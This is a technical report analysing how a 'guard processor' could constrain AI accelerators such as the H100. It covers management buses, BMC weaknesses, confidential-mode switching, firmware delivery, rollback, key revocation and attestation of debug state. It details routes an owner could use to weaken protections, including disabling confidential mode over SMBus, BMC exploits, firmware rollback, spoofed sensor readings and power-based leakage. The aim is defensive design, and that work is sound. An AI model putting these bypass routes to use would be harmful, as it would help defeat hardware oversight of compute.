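|---|---|---|---|
| 1–9 | Controller | 1001000 0 | The sensor's address, then 0 for "write" |
| 10–18 | Controller | 00000000 | The number of the register to read |
| 19–27 | Controller | 1001000 1 | The same address, then 1 for "read" |
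| 28–36 | Sensor | 00100100 | 36 whole degrees |
| 37–45 | Sensor | 01110000 | 112/256 of a degree, or 0.4375 |

The 45 cycles take about 0.11 milliseconds at 400 kHz. To change a setting, the controller sends the address, the register number and the new value.

I2C and SMBus transactions don't identify the controller. SMBus allows an extra check byte, which catches errors from electrical noise but not forged commands, because anyone can calculate it. A person with a probe on the two wires can therefore send the same commands as the BMC, unless the chip blocks them or a higher-level protocol requires authentication. I3C assigns addresses automatically and lets a chip send interrupts over the same two wires, but it doesn't authenticate the controller either.

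### MCTP, PLDM and SPDM

Accelerators have too many sensors and settings for operators to learn a separate register map for each product, so DMTF publishes common protocols that run on top of the bus.

The Management Component Transport Protocol (MCTP) carries messages between components inside a server. It gives each component an endpoint number, splits long messages into packets and reassembles them on arrival. DMTF's *MCTP and PLDM Enhacements for OCP Use Cases* compares MCTP's role to that of TCP/IP on the internet. MCTP runs over SMBus, I2C, I3C, USB and PCIe, so the same command may be able to reach an accelerator by several routes. A guard processor that blocked the command only on PCIe would not stop it from arriving over SMBus.

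The accelerator can also start an exchange. If a module uses MCTP over SMBus, the Open Compute Project requires the BMC to be able to act as either the controller or the responding chip. A filter that covered only the BMC's requests would therefore miss messages that the accelerator initiates.

The Platform Level Data Model (PLDM) defines what many of the messages mean. *OCP GPU & Accelerator Management Interfaces*, by Blocker, Bodner and colleagues, describes how engineers at NVIDIA, Microsoft and Google want accelerators to use it. Version 0.5 defines sensors for temperature, power and health, which the BMC must be able to read once a second. It also defines "effectors", which control the device. The required ones set a power limit, reset the device and restore its default settings. A separate part of PLDM handles firmware updates.

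The Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) lets the BMC verify an accelerator's identity. The BMC first identifies a card by reading the maker's name and serial number from a small memory chip, but a counterfeit card could store the same text. With SPDM, the BMC requests the accelerator's certificate and sends a random challenge for the accelerator to sign. The BMC then requests signed measurements of the firmware.

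These checks mostly authenticate the accelerator to the BMC. Blocker and colleagues require an accelerator to support certificates, challenges and fresh measurements, but not encrypted sessions or a way for the BMC to prove its identity. SPDM can do more, and NVIDIA's driver uses it to set up the H100's encrypted session with a tenant. But an accelerator that met only the version 0.5 requirements could prove its identity to the BMC and still accept commands from an impostor. The Open Compute Project has since published version 1.

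### From the operator's network to the accelerator

On a baseboard with several accelerators, a request typically passes through two management computers:

1. The operator sends a web request to the BMC's network address. The usual format is Redfish, another DMTF standard.
2. The BMC passes the request to a second controller on the accelerator baseboard. DMTF's *GPU Profile Use Cases* calls this the accelerator management controller.
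3. The second controller exchanges MCTP messages with the accelerator, and the answer returns by the same route.

OpenBMC's *nvidia-gpu*, a code change to an open-source BMC program, documents a BMC on NVIDIA's GB200 reading a GPU temperature of 36.4375 °C over MCTP and displaying it through Redfish. The message used a vendor-defined format that extends the Open Compute Project's specification, so the published specification does not list every command a GPU may accept.

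Plug-in cards have a shorter route. AMD's *Alveo Card Out-of-Band Management Specification for Server BMC* describes a small "satellite controller" on each card that communicates with the BMC through the SMBus pins on the PCIe edge connector, using PLDM over MCTP among other protocols. The specification covers several kinds of card, including the V70, which AMD sells for running AI models, so the arrangement is not limited to NVIDIA.

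### Commands and their consequences

NVIDIA doesn't publish its full command list for Hopper baseboards. Its *Collateral References* gives only a document number in NVOnline, the company's portal for partners. BMC software that Google publishes gives a partial view, including commands to set a GPU's confidential mode, its "protection options" and its error-injection mode, which operators use to test how a system handles faults. Other files in the collection cover firmware, diagnostics and debug tokens, and the collection also includes configuration files for NVIDIA's GB200.

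| Commands | Evidence on accelerators | Consequence for a guard processor |
|---|---|---|
| Telemetry: temperature, power, errors, identity | Required by the OAM standard; shown working on GB200 | Reveals activity and gives a program a slow way to signal |
| Power limit | Documented for NVIDIA's eight-GPU baseboards | Slows the accelerator |
| Reset | Documented for the H100 | Stops work and ends encrypted sessions |
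| Configuration | Switch for confidential mode documented for the H100; other commands named in Google's code | Can turn off protections |
| Firmware update | Required by the OAM standard | Could change how the accelerator behaves, if it accepts the new firmware |

The names in Google's code don't show which commands a particular GPU accepts, or what authority the sender needs. The debug-token files deserve the most attention because they suggest that an operator could unlock debugging over the management network, without attaching a probe to the JTAG pins. The token would still need a valid signature if NVIDIA's scheme resembles Caliptra's.

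Power limits are safer because, according to NVIDIA's *Managing Power Capping*, a GPU applies the lowest of the limits it receives from its start-up firmware, software on the host and the management bus. An owner therefore can't use the bus to exceed the firmware's maximum. In NVIDIA's example, the allowed range is 200 to 1,000 watts and the default is 700. When the operator limits the whole server to 6 kilowatts, the GPU's limit falls to 562 watts.

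A program on the accelerator could leak data through telemetry by varying its power use. The Open Compute Project recommends that power sensors be accurate to within 2%, so a deliberate pattern of high and low power would be easy to see in the readings. If each one-second reading carried one bit, a 256-bit key would take a little over four minutes to send, and the 80 GB in an H100's memory would take about 20,000 years. A guard processor can therefore allow ordinary temperature and power readings without much risk to model weights, as long as workloads can't read the link keys.

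Blocker and colleagues require a reset command that restores default settings. Besides interrupting work, a reset could replace a setting with a less restrictive default. A guard's designer would need to know whether any protection depends on a setting that this command clears.

### The switch for confidential mode

Nertney warns that access to the BMC's sideband could be "catastrophic" in the wrong hands. Normally, a technician who logs in can update the GPU's firmware and read its performance counters. In confidential mode, the H100 closes every path that might reach tenant data and limits the rest to anonymous "card health" information.

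In *Hopper Confidential Computing*, a joint presentation by NVIDIA and Microsoft, Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud (2023) add that the management bus keeps limited access to functions such as GPU reset, even in confidential mode. The bus can therefore do more than report readings. This access poses little risk of exposing a tenant's secrets, because a reset destroys them.

The BMC can also change the mode itself. Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud describe the sequence:

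1. The BMC sends a request over SMBus, or the host sends one over PCIe, to write the new mode to a memory chip beside the GPU.
2. The host resets the GPU. The mode cannot change without a reset.
3. The GPU's firmware erases its memory, internal state and session keys. PCIe access to the GPU's memory stays blocked until it has finished.
4. The firmware sets the GPU's internal firewalls for the new mode and opens the PCIe connection.
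5. If confidential mode is on, the tenant's driver sets up an encrypted session and requests an attestation report, which states the mode.

NVIDIA's *Managing the Confidential Computing Mode* explains how an administrator can set the mode for a single server or choose a default for a whole cluster. The software that does this runs on Kubernetes, a widely used system for managing programs across many servers.

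The erasure protects a tenant's data, but an owner loses only the time it takes to load another copy of the model. A guard processor could counter the switch by blocking data until it receives an attestation report showing that confidential mode is on. Because a reset erases the session keys and breaks the encrypted connection, the guard would detect it and could require a new report. One check after each reset would be enough, since the mode can't change between resets. This defence is an inference from the H100's design, and it works only if the accelerator can't get useful data by another route.

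The guard should also reject developer mode. Nertney's account suggests that JTAG stays off in this mode, but Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud state that the mode's protections are off, although the driver uses the same paths as in confidential mode.

### Weaknesses in management controllers

A secure command format gives little protection if an attacker can take over the computer that sends the commands. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports that the company's security researchers, working without source code, found 18 vulnerabilities in BMC firmware that many data centres use and developed nine working exploits.

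Some of the flaws were old or basic. One weakness in the login process had been public since 2013. The firmware encrypted its stored passwords but kept the keys beside them. A memory error let an attacker run code on the BMC without logging in, and the firmware lacked standard defences that make such errors harder to exploit.

The researchers then gained control of the host server's operating system from the BMC and showed that the BMC could rewrite the host's firmware settings, including the one that enables secure boot. An operator can switch confidential mode on or off from two places, the host and the BMC, and someone who controlled the BMC could probably use either. NVIDIA doesn't report that its researchers attacked a GPU this way.

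The firmware came from American Megatrends (AMI), which received the details and patched the flaws. AMI also sells an add-on that extends its BMC software to NVIDIA GPU boards, although there is no evidence that the vulnerable version ran on a GPU baseboard. Flaws also occur in smaller controllers, such as the one in NVIDIA's B300 systems.

These flaws matter most when an outsider wants to steal a model. A data centre can reduce that risk by patching the BMC and isolating the management network. Neither step constrains the owner, who already has the password and can install different BMC software where the hardware allows it. A guard processor that relied on the BMC for information would therefore depend on a computer controlled by its adversary, the owner.

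### Access to voltage regulators

The management bus may also connect to voltage regulators, the circuits that convert a server's supply to the low voltages a chip needs. Many regulators accept commands over PMBus, a protocol built on SMBus. Blocker and colleagues include regulator readings in the sensor data that accelerators report, but they do not list voltage among the settings that a BMC must be able to change.

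A BMC may be able to bypass that limit. NVIDIA's list of reference documents includes a command for reading and writing directly over I2C. An operator could use such a command to address any chip on a bus that the BMC controls, including a regulator if the board connects one to that bus. The OAM standard places the accelerator's regulators on the module, so the module's maker decides whether they share the management bus.

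In their survey *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems*, Wang and Oswald (2024) find that fault attacks on GPUs often use software controls for voltage, frequency or power state, whereas attacks on CPUs often involve physical equipment. Write access to a voltage regulator could therefore let an attacker cause voltage faults remotely, without bench equipment, which would make fault attacks far more useful to an owner with thousands of accelerators.

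However, the bus is too slow for precise faults. Sending a regulator its address, a command and a two-byte voltage takes 36 clock cycles, or 36 microseconds at 1 MHz. A processor running at 1.5 GHz completes 54,000 cycles in that time, so an attacker could not target one instruction in a signature check. A longer drop in voltage would cause errors in many places and often crash the GPU. Wang and Oswald note that AI workloads tolerate random errors fairly well but are vulnerable to targeted ones. The possibility of a remote attack on accelerators through their regulators is therefore an inference, and the lack of precision is a serious practical obstacle.

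### The management module as a guard

A guard processor could also use the access that makes the management bus dangerous. Petrie and Aarne consider placing the guard in the server's management hardware, either by replacing the BMC or by using a DC-SCM, a standard plug-in module for server management and security. NVIDIA's NVL72 racks use a slightly smaller version with the same electrical connections.

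The module's main attraction is that it can be deployed quickly, because a data centre can replace it without replacing the motherboard. Replacing it is unlikely to slow the accelerators, since their data doesn't pass through the module. The module already receives power readings, which can help show what kind of work an accelerator is doing. Petrie and Aarne also suggest that it might read HBM directly over PCIe.

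That last option conflicts with confidential mode. Petrie and Aarne note that NVIDIA's current version blocks other devices from reading GPU memory directly. This would keep out a guard in the management module as well as a curious operator. NVIDIA would have to create an exception for the guard, and that exception would itself need protection.

The module's position off the main data path is also a weakness. Petrie and Aarne warn that an attacker could more easily feed it false readings there. An owner might put a device on the bus that reports a cool, idle GPU while the real one trains a model. Signed readings would make this harder, but the accelerator would keep working if the owner disconnected the module.

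The module could have more control if the accelerator needed regular permission from it to run. Petrie and Aarne describe possible firmware that would stop an accelerator unless the maker or a regulator periodically renewed its authorisation. These renewals could travel over a slow bus, because a 1,000-byte licence would take about 23 milliseconds at 400 kHz. The module could also lower a GPU's power limit, and host software could not raise it because the GPU applies the strictest limit. But the module would need much stronger software than the BMC firmware that NVIDIA tested.

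The BMC would still matter if the guard were in a network card instead. On NVIDIA's BlueField-3, a network card with its own processors, the BMC can enable or disable the host's access to an interface called RShim, according to NVIDIA's *NIC Subsystem Management*. RShim lets the host use the card's console and load start-up software. A guard on such a card would have to prevent the owner from re-enabling the host's RShim access with a management command.

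### Answers to the three questions

The management bus can carry firmware to an accelerator, which should verify it before running it. None of the commands described here loads an ordinary AI workload, so an owner who wanted to load one over the bus would probably need altered firmware or a debug unlock first.

The bus can read out health data, errors and identity, but no public document describes an ordinary management command that returns model weights. This could change as the standards grow. Blocker and colleagues plan to add "support dumps" and debug logs, which engineers would request when a device fails. A dump that included HBM or a control processor's memory could expose weights or keys, so the maker would have to disclose what each dump contains.

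The bus can disable one of the H100's protections, confidential mode, through a documented and supported function. An owner can do this without a physical attack or a signature from NVIDIA, so it is easier than any route through JTAG, scan or fuses. The bus may also be able to turn off other protections, but that depends on commands such as those for debug tokens and protection options, and NVIDIA has not published the rules for these commands.

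## Firmware that arrives outside the encrypted links

Firmware can reach an accelerator by several routes, including the management bus. An accelerator needs some firmware before its data links work, so at least part of the firmware has to arrive another way. A guard processor on the data links can't inspect that part, so the main defence is the signature check in secure boot.

### Flash, updates and recovery images

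Devices in data centres usually keep their firmware in a small flash chip on the board. *Flashless/Streaming Boot using OCP, PCIe, and DMTF Standards* (Sampath, 2024) attributes this to flash memory's low cost, simple interface and predictable speed. The device reads the chip over a few dedicated wires, typically at 20 to 100 megabits per second, so the firmware does not cross PCIe or NVLink.

An owner can rewrite the flash with ordinary software, such as the program AMD (2025) publishes for doing so from the host on its Instinct accelerators. A more capable attacker could insert a device between the flash chip and the processor. CHIPS Alliance warns that someone with reasonable skill could use such a device to bypass a separate security chip, presumably by sending approved firmware to the security chip and different firmware to the processor.

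Firmware can also arrive over the management bus. DMTF's *Platform Level Data Model (PLDM) for Firmware Update Specification* (2023) defines the messages. The BMC offers a package, and the device requests it piece by piece, so the device controls the pace and can request damaged pieces again. AMI lists this type of update as a function of its BMC software for NVIDIA GPUs. A package can contain several components, and an update may replace only some of them, so a guard processor would need the version of each.

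Neither route helps if a failed update leaves the device unable to start. *Firmware Recovery Protocols* (Joseph, 2025), a proposal to the OpenBMC project, states that GPUs, CPUs and network cards also support recovery protocols for this case. The BMC typically sends a small first image over SMBus. Once that image is running, the device can accept the rest as a normal PLDM update.

| Route | Sender | Visible to a guard processor on PCIe? | Evidence |
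|---|---|---|---|
| Board flash | Flash chip beside the accelerator | No | Documented for AMD's accelerators; the H100's threat model covers it |
| Management-bus update | BMC | Only if the BMC uses PCIe | Documented for NVIDIA GPUs |
| Recovery image | BMC | No, over SMBus or I3C | Reported for GPUs in general |
| Streaming boot | BMC or similar controller | Not for the first firmware | Documented in Caliptra's design; inferred for accelerators |
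| Driver load | Host software | Yes | Documented for the H100 |

### The recovery interface

The Open Compute Project's recovery standard defines a set of registers that the BMC can read and write in a device that has no working firmware. CHIPS Alliance's *Recovery flow* describes how a version for Caliptra works over I3C:

1. The device reports that it is in recovery mode and waiting for an image.
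2. The BMC reads the device's identity and the recovery functions it supports.
3. The BMC states the image's size and sends it in pieces. When the device's buffer is full, it refuses more data until it has caught up.
4. The BMC tells the device to activate the image.
5. The device verifies the image cryptographically. It then reports an error, asks for the next image, or reports that it is healthy.

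The BMC never proves its identity in this sequence, so the protection against a hostile sender is the verification in step 5.

An owner can use this route without waiting for a fault, because the standard includes a command that puts a device into recovery mode at the next reset, and OAM modules can have a pin for the same purpose. This would matter if a device accepted old firmware in recovery mode that it refused at a normal start. Applying the same version check in both cases prevents this, but a guard processor's designer would have to confirm that each accelerator does this.

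### Streaming boot

Some designs load firmware this way at every start and need no flash, an approach called streaming boot. Sampath gives several reasons for it: malicious firmware can survive in flash when the server restarts, flash chips wear out, and a data centre with many thousands of them has trouble keeping them all up to date.

A fast PCIe device must begin setting up its link within 100 milliseconds of a reset, but Sampath estimates that sending 200 kB of early firmware over SMBus would take about four seconds. Even I3C at 12.5 MHz would need about 0.14 seconds. Sampath therefore proposes that the server hold back the PCIe links until the early firmware is running. With this arrangement, the accelerator executes code before any traffic reaches a guard processor on PCIe.

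Caliptra 2.1 includes streaming boot as a normal way to start. Caliptra's built-in code receives its firmware over I3C from a BMC or similar controller, verifies it and runs it. Caliptra then receives a signed manifest listing the approved firmware for the rest of the chip and loads the companion controller's firmware. The companion controller fetches the remaining images through PLDM, and Caliptra checks each one against the manifest. Chips can also boot from flash. CHIPS Alliance's *AXI driven Caliptra recovery flow* describes a variant in which the companion controller copies firmware from external memory into the same recovery interface, but I3C is the default.

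It is unclear how soon data-centre accelerators will start this way. Microsoft reports broad adoption of Caliptra since version 1.0, but that generation did not include streaming boot. The industry is clearly interested. CHIPS Alliance's programme for the 2026 OCP Global Summit lists a panel of NVIDIA, AMD, Arm, Microsoft and Oracle on managing AI racks, with topics including Caliptra and a version of the recovery interface that runs over USB.

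Streaming boot could help a guard processor, because an accelerator without flash depends on another device for firmware every time it starts. If the guard were that device, it could choose the firmware version or withhold firmware. However, an accelerator that accepts a signed image from any sender would accept one from a controller the owner attached to the bus. To prevent this, the guard would need a secure enclosure around the bus or an accelerator that checked the sender's identity.

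### How the H100 starts

The H100 gets some of its firmware from the host's driver. Gu and colleagues reconstructed the sequence from NVIDIA's open driver code, its patents and a forum post by an NVIDIA engineer.

| Order | Component | What it checks | Where the checked firmware comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | External root of trust, a separate Microchip controller on some boards | The Foundation Security Processor's firmware | Probably board flash |
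| 2 | Foundation Security Processor (FSP) | Its own firmware, using code built into the silicon, and then the first code for the GPU System Processor | Probably board flash, then the driver |
| 3 | GPU System Processor (GSP), which initialises the GPU and manages its resources | Its main firmware, using the first code that the FSP approved | The driver |
| 4 | SEC2, which sets up protected memory and appears to produce attestation reports | Not public | Not public |

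The driver places two NVIDIA-signed images for the GSP in ordinary system memory, which the host can read and change. It sends the FSP a message containing the first image's location, hashes, public keys and signatures. The FSP copies the image into the GPU before verifying it, so later changes in system memory have no effect. The verified code from the first image then copies and verifies the second image in the same way, and the GSP starts running it.

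The message includes the public keys, so the FSP must have a separate way to check that they are NVIDIA's. Otherwise, an owner could sign an image and send the matching public key. The FSP probably compares the keys with a hash in fuses or in its built-in code, as Caliptra does, but this is an inference.

According to the forum post, the GSP starts SEC2 in the last handover, but this is hidden inside the GPU and Gu and colleagues could not observe how it happens. They also found that the sequence had changed with Blackwell. The driver code suggests that SEC2 can start the GSP on Blackwell, much as the FSP does on Hopper. A list of firmware to check on the H100 may therefore be wrong for Blackwell GPUs.

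A guard processor on PCIe would see only part of this sequence. The GSP images cross the link before the GPU and the driver have agreed on session keys, so the guard could compare them with a list of approved versions and block any that aren't on it. The GPU fetches the images itself, so the guard would have to follow the GPU's reads of system memory. The firmware for the FSP, which checks whether the GSP's first code is genuine, probably never crosses the link.

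### What a signature proves

A valid signature shows that the holder of the maker's signing key approved the firmware image and that nobody has altered it since. Nertney writes that NVIDIA's GPUs run only firmware signed by NVIDIA, and that hardware prevents changes to the loaded code until the next reset. An owner who writes new firmware therefore can't run it on an H100 without finding a flaw in the check, inducing a fault or obtaining the key. This answers much of the code-loading question, whichever route the firmware takes.

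Secure boot does not restrict the AI programs that customers write for the GPU. These programs arrive over the data links, where the guard processor can check them. A signature also does not show that the firmware still enforces a particular limit, since the maker can sign a version without that limit.

In March 2021, NVIDIA released a driver that accidentally disabled a limiter on its GeForce RTX 3060, a graphics card for gamers. The limiter halved the card's speed at mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Smith (2021) reported in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* that driver 470.05, released to developers and Windows testers, let the card mine at full speed. Two German technology sites confirmed this in tests. An NVIDIA spokesperson told TechRadar, for *Did Nvidia just unlock RTX 3060 cryptomining by mistake?*, that the driver contained "code used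 for internal development" that removed the limiter "in some configurations".

The card accepted the driver because NVIDIA's signature was genuine. NVIDIA withdrew the download but could not recall copies already downloaded, and the driver had no expiry date. The damage was limited because, as Smith notes, other checks still worked, including one on the width of the PCIe connection, and the driver was for Windows, while industrial miners preferred Linux.

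The RTX 3060 is a consumer card, and its owners installed the driver normally rather than through a sideband interface. But makers of AI accelerators also need internal builds for development, and a signed build that skipped a guard processor's restrictions would be as hard to recall as that driver. It is not publicly known whether this has happened with data-centre firmware.

A maker could also sign such a build deliberately, for a favoured customer or under a government order. If the accelerator's owner signs its firmware, as a company that designs its own chips might, the signature requirement does not constrain the owner.

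### Old versions and rollback counters

Old firmware with a known flaw keeps its valid signature. Operators often want to return to an older version because an update can cause crashes or slow a workload. AMD's firmware tool lets them "update or rollback" Instinct accelerators to any supported version. For the MI250, the supported versions include the original release and six maintenance updates. AMD recommends the latest because each update includes the earlier fixes, so an operator who rolls back loses some of them. The existence of the rollback function doesn't show whether the accelerator itself would reject a version with a serious security flaw.

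A rollback counter can block such a version without blocking every older release. In Caliptra, the signed part of each image includes a security version number, separate from the ordinary release number, and the counter sets the minimum allowed. The table shows an invented series of releases in which the third fixes a security flaw.

| Release | Security version | With a minimum of 3 | With a minimum of 4 |
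|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3 | Runs | Refused |
| 1.1 | 3 | Runs | Refused |
| 1.2, with the fix | 4 | Runs | Runs |
| 1.3 | 4 | Runs | Runs |

Once the minimum is 4, an operator who has a problem with release 1.3 can return to 1.2 but not to the flawed versions. CHIPS Alliance expects makers to raise the minimum sparingly.

Installing release 1.2 does not block release 1.0 until someone also burns the fuse that raises the minimum version. CHIPS Alliance leaves the rules for authorising this to the chip's designer. An owner who wants to keep a flawed version could avoid both installing the update and burning the fuse. A rollback counter therefore works well against an intruder who tries to downgrade a well-run data centre, but less well against the data centre's owner. A counter would not have undone the RTX 3060 release either, because miners had no reason to install a later driver that raised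 the minimum.

Caliptra also has a fuse that turns the counter off, meant for servers in which another component manages rollback. CHIPS Alliance allows makers to burn the fuse in the factory or after sale. On an accelerator under a guard processor, burning it would let any old firmware version run again, as long as the chip still accepted the key that signed that version.

### Revoking keys and images

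If a signing key leaks, the maker can revoke it by burning a fuse, which makes the chip reject everything signed with that key. Caliptra can store hashes for four of the maker's elliptic-curve keys, along with either four ML-DSA keys or 32 keys of an older quantum-resistant type. Revoking a key is a clumsy way to stop one bad image, because it also blocks every good image signed with that key. A maker with four keys can revoke only three before it is down to its last one.

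According to Nertney, servers with Ampere GPUs, the generation before Hopper, added an external root of trust that checks whether NVIDIA has revoked a given firmware version. Nertney does not explain how the root of trust receives new revocations. If they arrive with firmware updates, an owner could avoid them by not updating.

A guard processor that required attestation before releasing session keys could deny them to an owner who refused to update the firmware. It would need a current list of approved versions, and the authority that maintains the list would have to remove a bad release quickly.

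### Sharing control of the firmware

On the H100, NVIDIA controls which firmware can run. The owner chooses among the signed versions that the GPU still accepts, and can deliver them without the guard processor detecting it. To share NVIDIA's control directly, the guard processor or the authority behind it would need a way to veto firmware, such as requiring the accelerator to check for a second signature before running any.

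Caliptra already supports two signatures, one from the maker and one from the owner. The owner's signature restricts which firmware can run only if the fuses contain a hash of the owner's key. Otherwise, Caliptra takes the owner's key from the firmware image, so anyone with an image signed by the maker can add an owner signature using their own key. Caliptra includes that key in its attestation but still runs the firmware.

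A governance scheme could put the hash of a regulator's key in those fuses. If the maker released an internal build by mistake, it would not run, because the regulator had never signed it. Old versions that the regulator had signed would still run, so the regulator would also need authority over the rollback counter. Its approval would have to cover the manifest as well as Caliptra's own firmware, because the manifest determines what the rest of the accelerator runs. Urgent security fixes would have to wait for the regulator's signature as well as the maker's.

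The maker may still be able to remove the second signer. CHIPS Alliance's *DOT I3C Recovery Protocol* covers chips that have lost the record of who owns them. An outside device can supply a backup of the record over I3C, or complete a challenge-response procedure that overrides the ownership lock. The override depends on the maker's key, and it burns a fuse that resets ownership. The override can rescue a chip that would otherwise be unusable, but it would also let the maker remove a regulator's key over a sideband interface. A regulator that didn't trust the maker would need a version of Caliptra whose override also required the regulator's signature.

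## How a guard processor can check that debug and test access is off

A guard processor on the data links can't monitor most sideband interfaces, but it can require the accelerator to send a signed report of its condition. It can then withhold the session keys until the report is satisfactory. This procedure is called attestation, and tenants already use it to check the GPUs they rent. It helps a guard processor only if the report covers debug and test access and the owner can't falsify it.

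### An attestation exchange with an H100

Nertney describes how a verifier checks an H100, as do Gu and colleagues. The verifier is normally a program in the tenant's protected virtual machine, but a guard processor could take its place.

1. The verifier generates a random number of at least 128 bits and sends it to the GPU.
2. The GPU puts the number in a report with measurements of its firmware and configuration, and signs the report with its attestation key.
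3. The verifier assembles a chain of five certificates. The GPU supplies the two for its attestation key and its fused identity key. The driver supplies the other three, which lead up to NVIDIA's root certificate. The verifier replaces the driver's copy of the root with its own, in case someone has tampered with the driver.
4. The verifier checks the signatures in the chain and asks an NVIDIA service whether any certificate has been revoked.
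5. It checks the report's signature and looks for the random number from step 1. An old, recorded report fails this test.
6. It reads the driver and VBIOS versions from the report, downloads NVIDIA's signed reference values for them, and compares the measurements. Any mismatch means that the GPU is not in the expected state.

NVIDIA also runs a remote service that performs most of these checks and returns a signed result. According to Nertney, the service's policy engine lets a verifier accept a GPU despite a mismatch if the verifier knows the cause. A guard processor would need a policy that the owner can't edit, or the owner could change it to accept mismatches that matter. Sites with no outside connection can run verification locally, but their data on revoked certificates may be out of date.

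The GPU can run without passing the check. Gu and colleagues write that after the checks, the user can choose to put the GPU into its ready state. In a setup with a guard processor, the user is the owner, so a bad report has consequences only if the guard withholds something.

### The device-mode measurement in SPDM

Most measurements are hashes, which mean little to a verifier without the expected values. DMTF's *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* (2025), version 1.4.0, also defines a 16-byte "device mode" measurement that any verifier can read directly. A device that supports it must place it at index 0xFE, so a guard processor would know where to look.

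Half of the measurement covers the life-cycle state: manufacturing, validation, normal operation, recovery, return for repair, or decommissioned. The other half covers debugging. Non-invasive debugging usually means observing a processor, while invasive debugging can halt it or change its memory. The table shows the five debug bits when someone opens an invasive debug session, closes it and then resets the device.

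| Condition reported | Session open | Session closed | After the reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-invasive debug mode is active | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Invasive debug mode is active | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Non-invasive debug mode has been active this reset cycle | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Invasive debug mode has been active this reset cycle | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Invasive debug mode has been active "at least once since exiting manufacturing mode" | 1 | 1 | 1 |

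The last bit would show whether someone had opened the chip for debugging and then restarted it normally, which Caliptra's attestation might not reveal. The chip would need permanent storage, such as a fuse, to keep the bit through a loss of power.

Each bit is paired with a second bit that indicates whether the device can report that condition, and a 0 means "no" only if the second bit is 1. A device can therefore follow the standard without reporting anything about debugging. A guard processor should treat an unreported condition as a failed check. The bits also don't identify the port or processor, and none is specific to scan chains or memory test ports. The manufacturing and validation modes are the nearest equivalents.

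### The debug flag in DICE certificates

DICE, a method from the industry body Trusted Computing Group, derives a chip's keys in layers as the chip starts. Each layer measures the next, uses that measurement to derive the next layer's secret, and issues a certificate describing that layer. The H100 derives its attestation key in a similar way.

The certificate can include a debug flag. Trusted Computing Group's *DICE Attestation Architecture* (2026), version 1.3 RC1, is a draft released for public review on 23 July 2026. It defines the flag as "The Target Environment can be debugged", where the target environment is the layer that the certificate describes. A separate mask shows which flags are meaningful. The verifier must ignore the debug flag if its mask bit is 0. If the certificate has no mask, every flag is meaningful.

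The draft is ambiguous about what a 0 means. Its definition is about whether someone *can* debug the layer, but in its example a 0 is a claim that debug mode is not active. These meanings differ for an accelerator with a debug unlock, which might have debugging off now and still accept an unlock token an hour later. A guard's designer would have to ask the maker which meaning applies.

DICE also allows stronger protection than a flag. If the debug setting contributes to a layer's secret, the chip will have different keys when debugging is on, even with identical firmware. Alternatively, the layer below can withhold the secret when debugging is on. Either way, a guard processor that accepts only the chip's usual key would reject a debug-enabled chip without relying on the flag. But the chip normally derives these keys at start-up, so neither measure would catch a later debug unlock.

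### Debug rules for protected PCIe devices

TDISP, a protocol in the PCIe standard, lets a protected virtual machine use a device such as a GPU directly over an encrypted link. Manocha (2025) describes its four states: unlocked, locked, running, and an error state that follows any security breach. For example, the device must enter the error state if someone changes certain configuration registers while the interface is locked or running.

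In a guide for device designers, Intel (2023) restates the debug rule of TDISP 1.0: "Debug capabilities must not affect the security of the device". They must also not compromise the confidentiality or integrity of the virtual machine's data. Intel recommends, but does not require, that a device report an enabled debug mode or an attached debugger through either SPDM's device-mode measurement or the DICE flags.

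The rules for link encryption may be more useful to a guard processor. Intel cites an implementation note in the PCIe encryption standard under which any debug change that could expose protected data should make the link insecure. Any interface that uses the link must then enter the error state. TDISP has no alert for this event because an attacker could block or delay one. Instead, the device has to stop working, and software that tries to read its registers usually gets only 1s. A guard processor on the link could therefore detect the change from the interruption.

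Like confidential mode, these rules protect a tenant but would not stop an owner, who could leave them switched off. It is also unclear how far they apply to the H100, because "Trusted I/O", the feature for such direct access, was disabled or unavailable on the system that Gu and colleagues tested.

### What current accelerators reveal

The H100's attestation report contains 64 measurement records. According to Gu and colleagues, each has a hash of a component such as firmware or configuration, along with its format and size. A separate block identifies the driver and firmware versions. Gu and colleagues don't name a record for JTAG, test modes or fuses in their description of the report. One of the 64 hashes could still cover such a setting, but an outsider can't tell from the hash alone.

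The GPU's mode is indirect evidence of whether debug and test access is off. Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud describe a report that includes the mode, so a verifier should be able to tell when the developer-tools variant of confidential mode is on. If the hardware works as Nertney describes, a valid report of full confidential mode also implies that JTAG is off, but it doesn't necessarily imply that factory test functions such as MATHS are off.

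The signed result from NVIDIA's remote service might also report debug status, because it is an Entity Attestation Token, a standard format that can include such a claim. Nertney does not list the claims in NVIDIA's tokens. If they include debug status, a guard's designer would need to know whether it comes from a hardware signal or the service infers it from matching firmware.

Newer standards call for more detail. The Open Compute Project's *OCP Profile for IETF Entity Attestation Token*, version 1.0, covers accelerators among other devices and requires the debug-status claim. It also recommends reporting fuse settings and the life-cycle state. The fuse settings can be reported as a hash without the raw value, so a verifier may again need the maker's reference value to interpret them. The profile does not show which products follow it.

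Formats and versions still vary. NVIDIA (2025) documents SPDM 1.1 for its network adapters, so a guard processor in a network card could not rely on every field of version 1.4. The internet standards body, IETF (2026), has a draft for a common format for attestation data from GPUs and other devices assigned to virtual machines. In *SoK* (2026), Wang, Huang and colleagues surveyed 51 designs for protected computing on accelerators, including the H100 and three other industry designs, and found that most lacked the security support needed to ensure correct attestation.

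None of these sources shows that an outside verifier can read the state of JTAG, test modes or fuses on any current accelerator. Some makers may report this state in vendor-specific records, so the designer of a guard processor would have to ask the makers what each record means.

### Reading the H100's registers from outside

Gu and colleagues tested part of the H100's protection without relying on the GPU's own report. Host software reaches the H100's control registers through a 16 MB window of memory addresses on the PCIe link. The researchers read the whole window, four bytes at a time, first with confidential mode off and then with it on.

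| Result of the read | Confidential mode off | Confidential mode on |
|---|---|---|
| A value other than zero | 7.94% | 0.02% (1,042 fields) |
| Zero | 11.81% | 99.78% |
| An error code | 80.25% | 0.19% |

The number of fields that returned a value fell from about 333,000 to 1,042. This is good evidence that confidential mode hides nearly all of these registers from host software. The firewall returns zeros for blocked registers, but an unused address could look the same, so a zero doesn't prove that a register is blocked.

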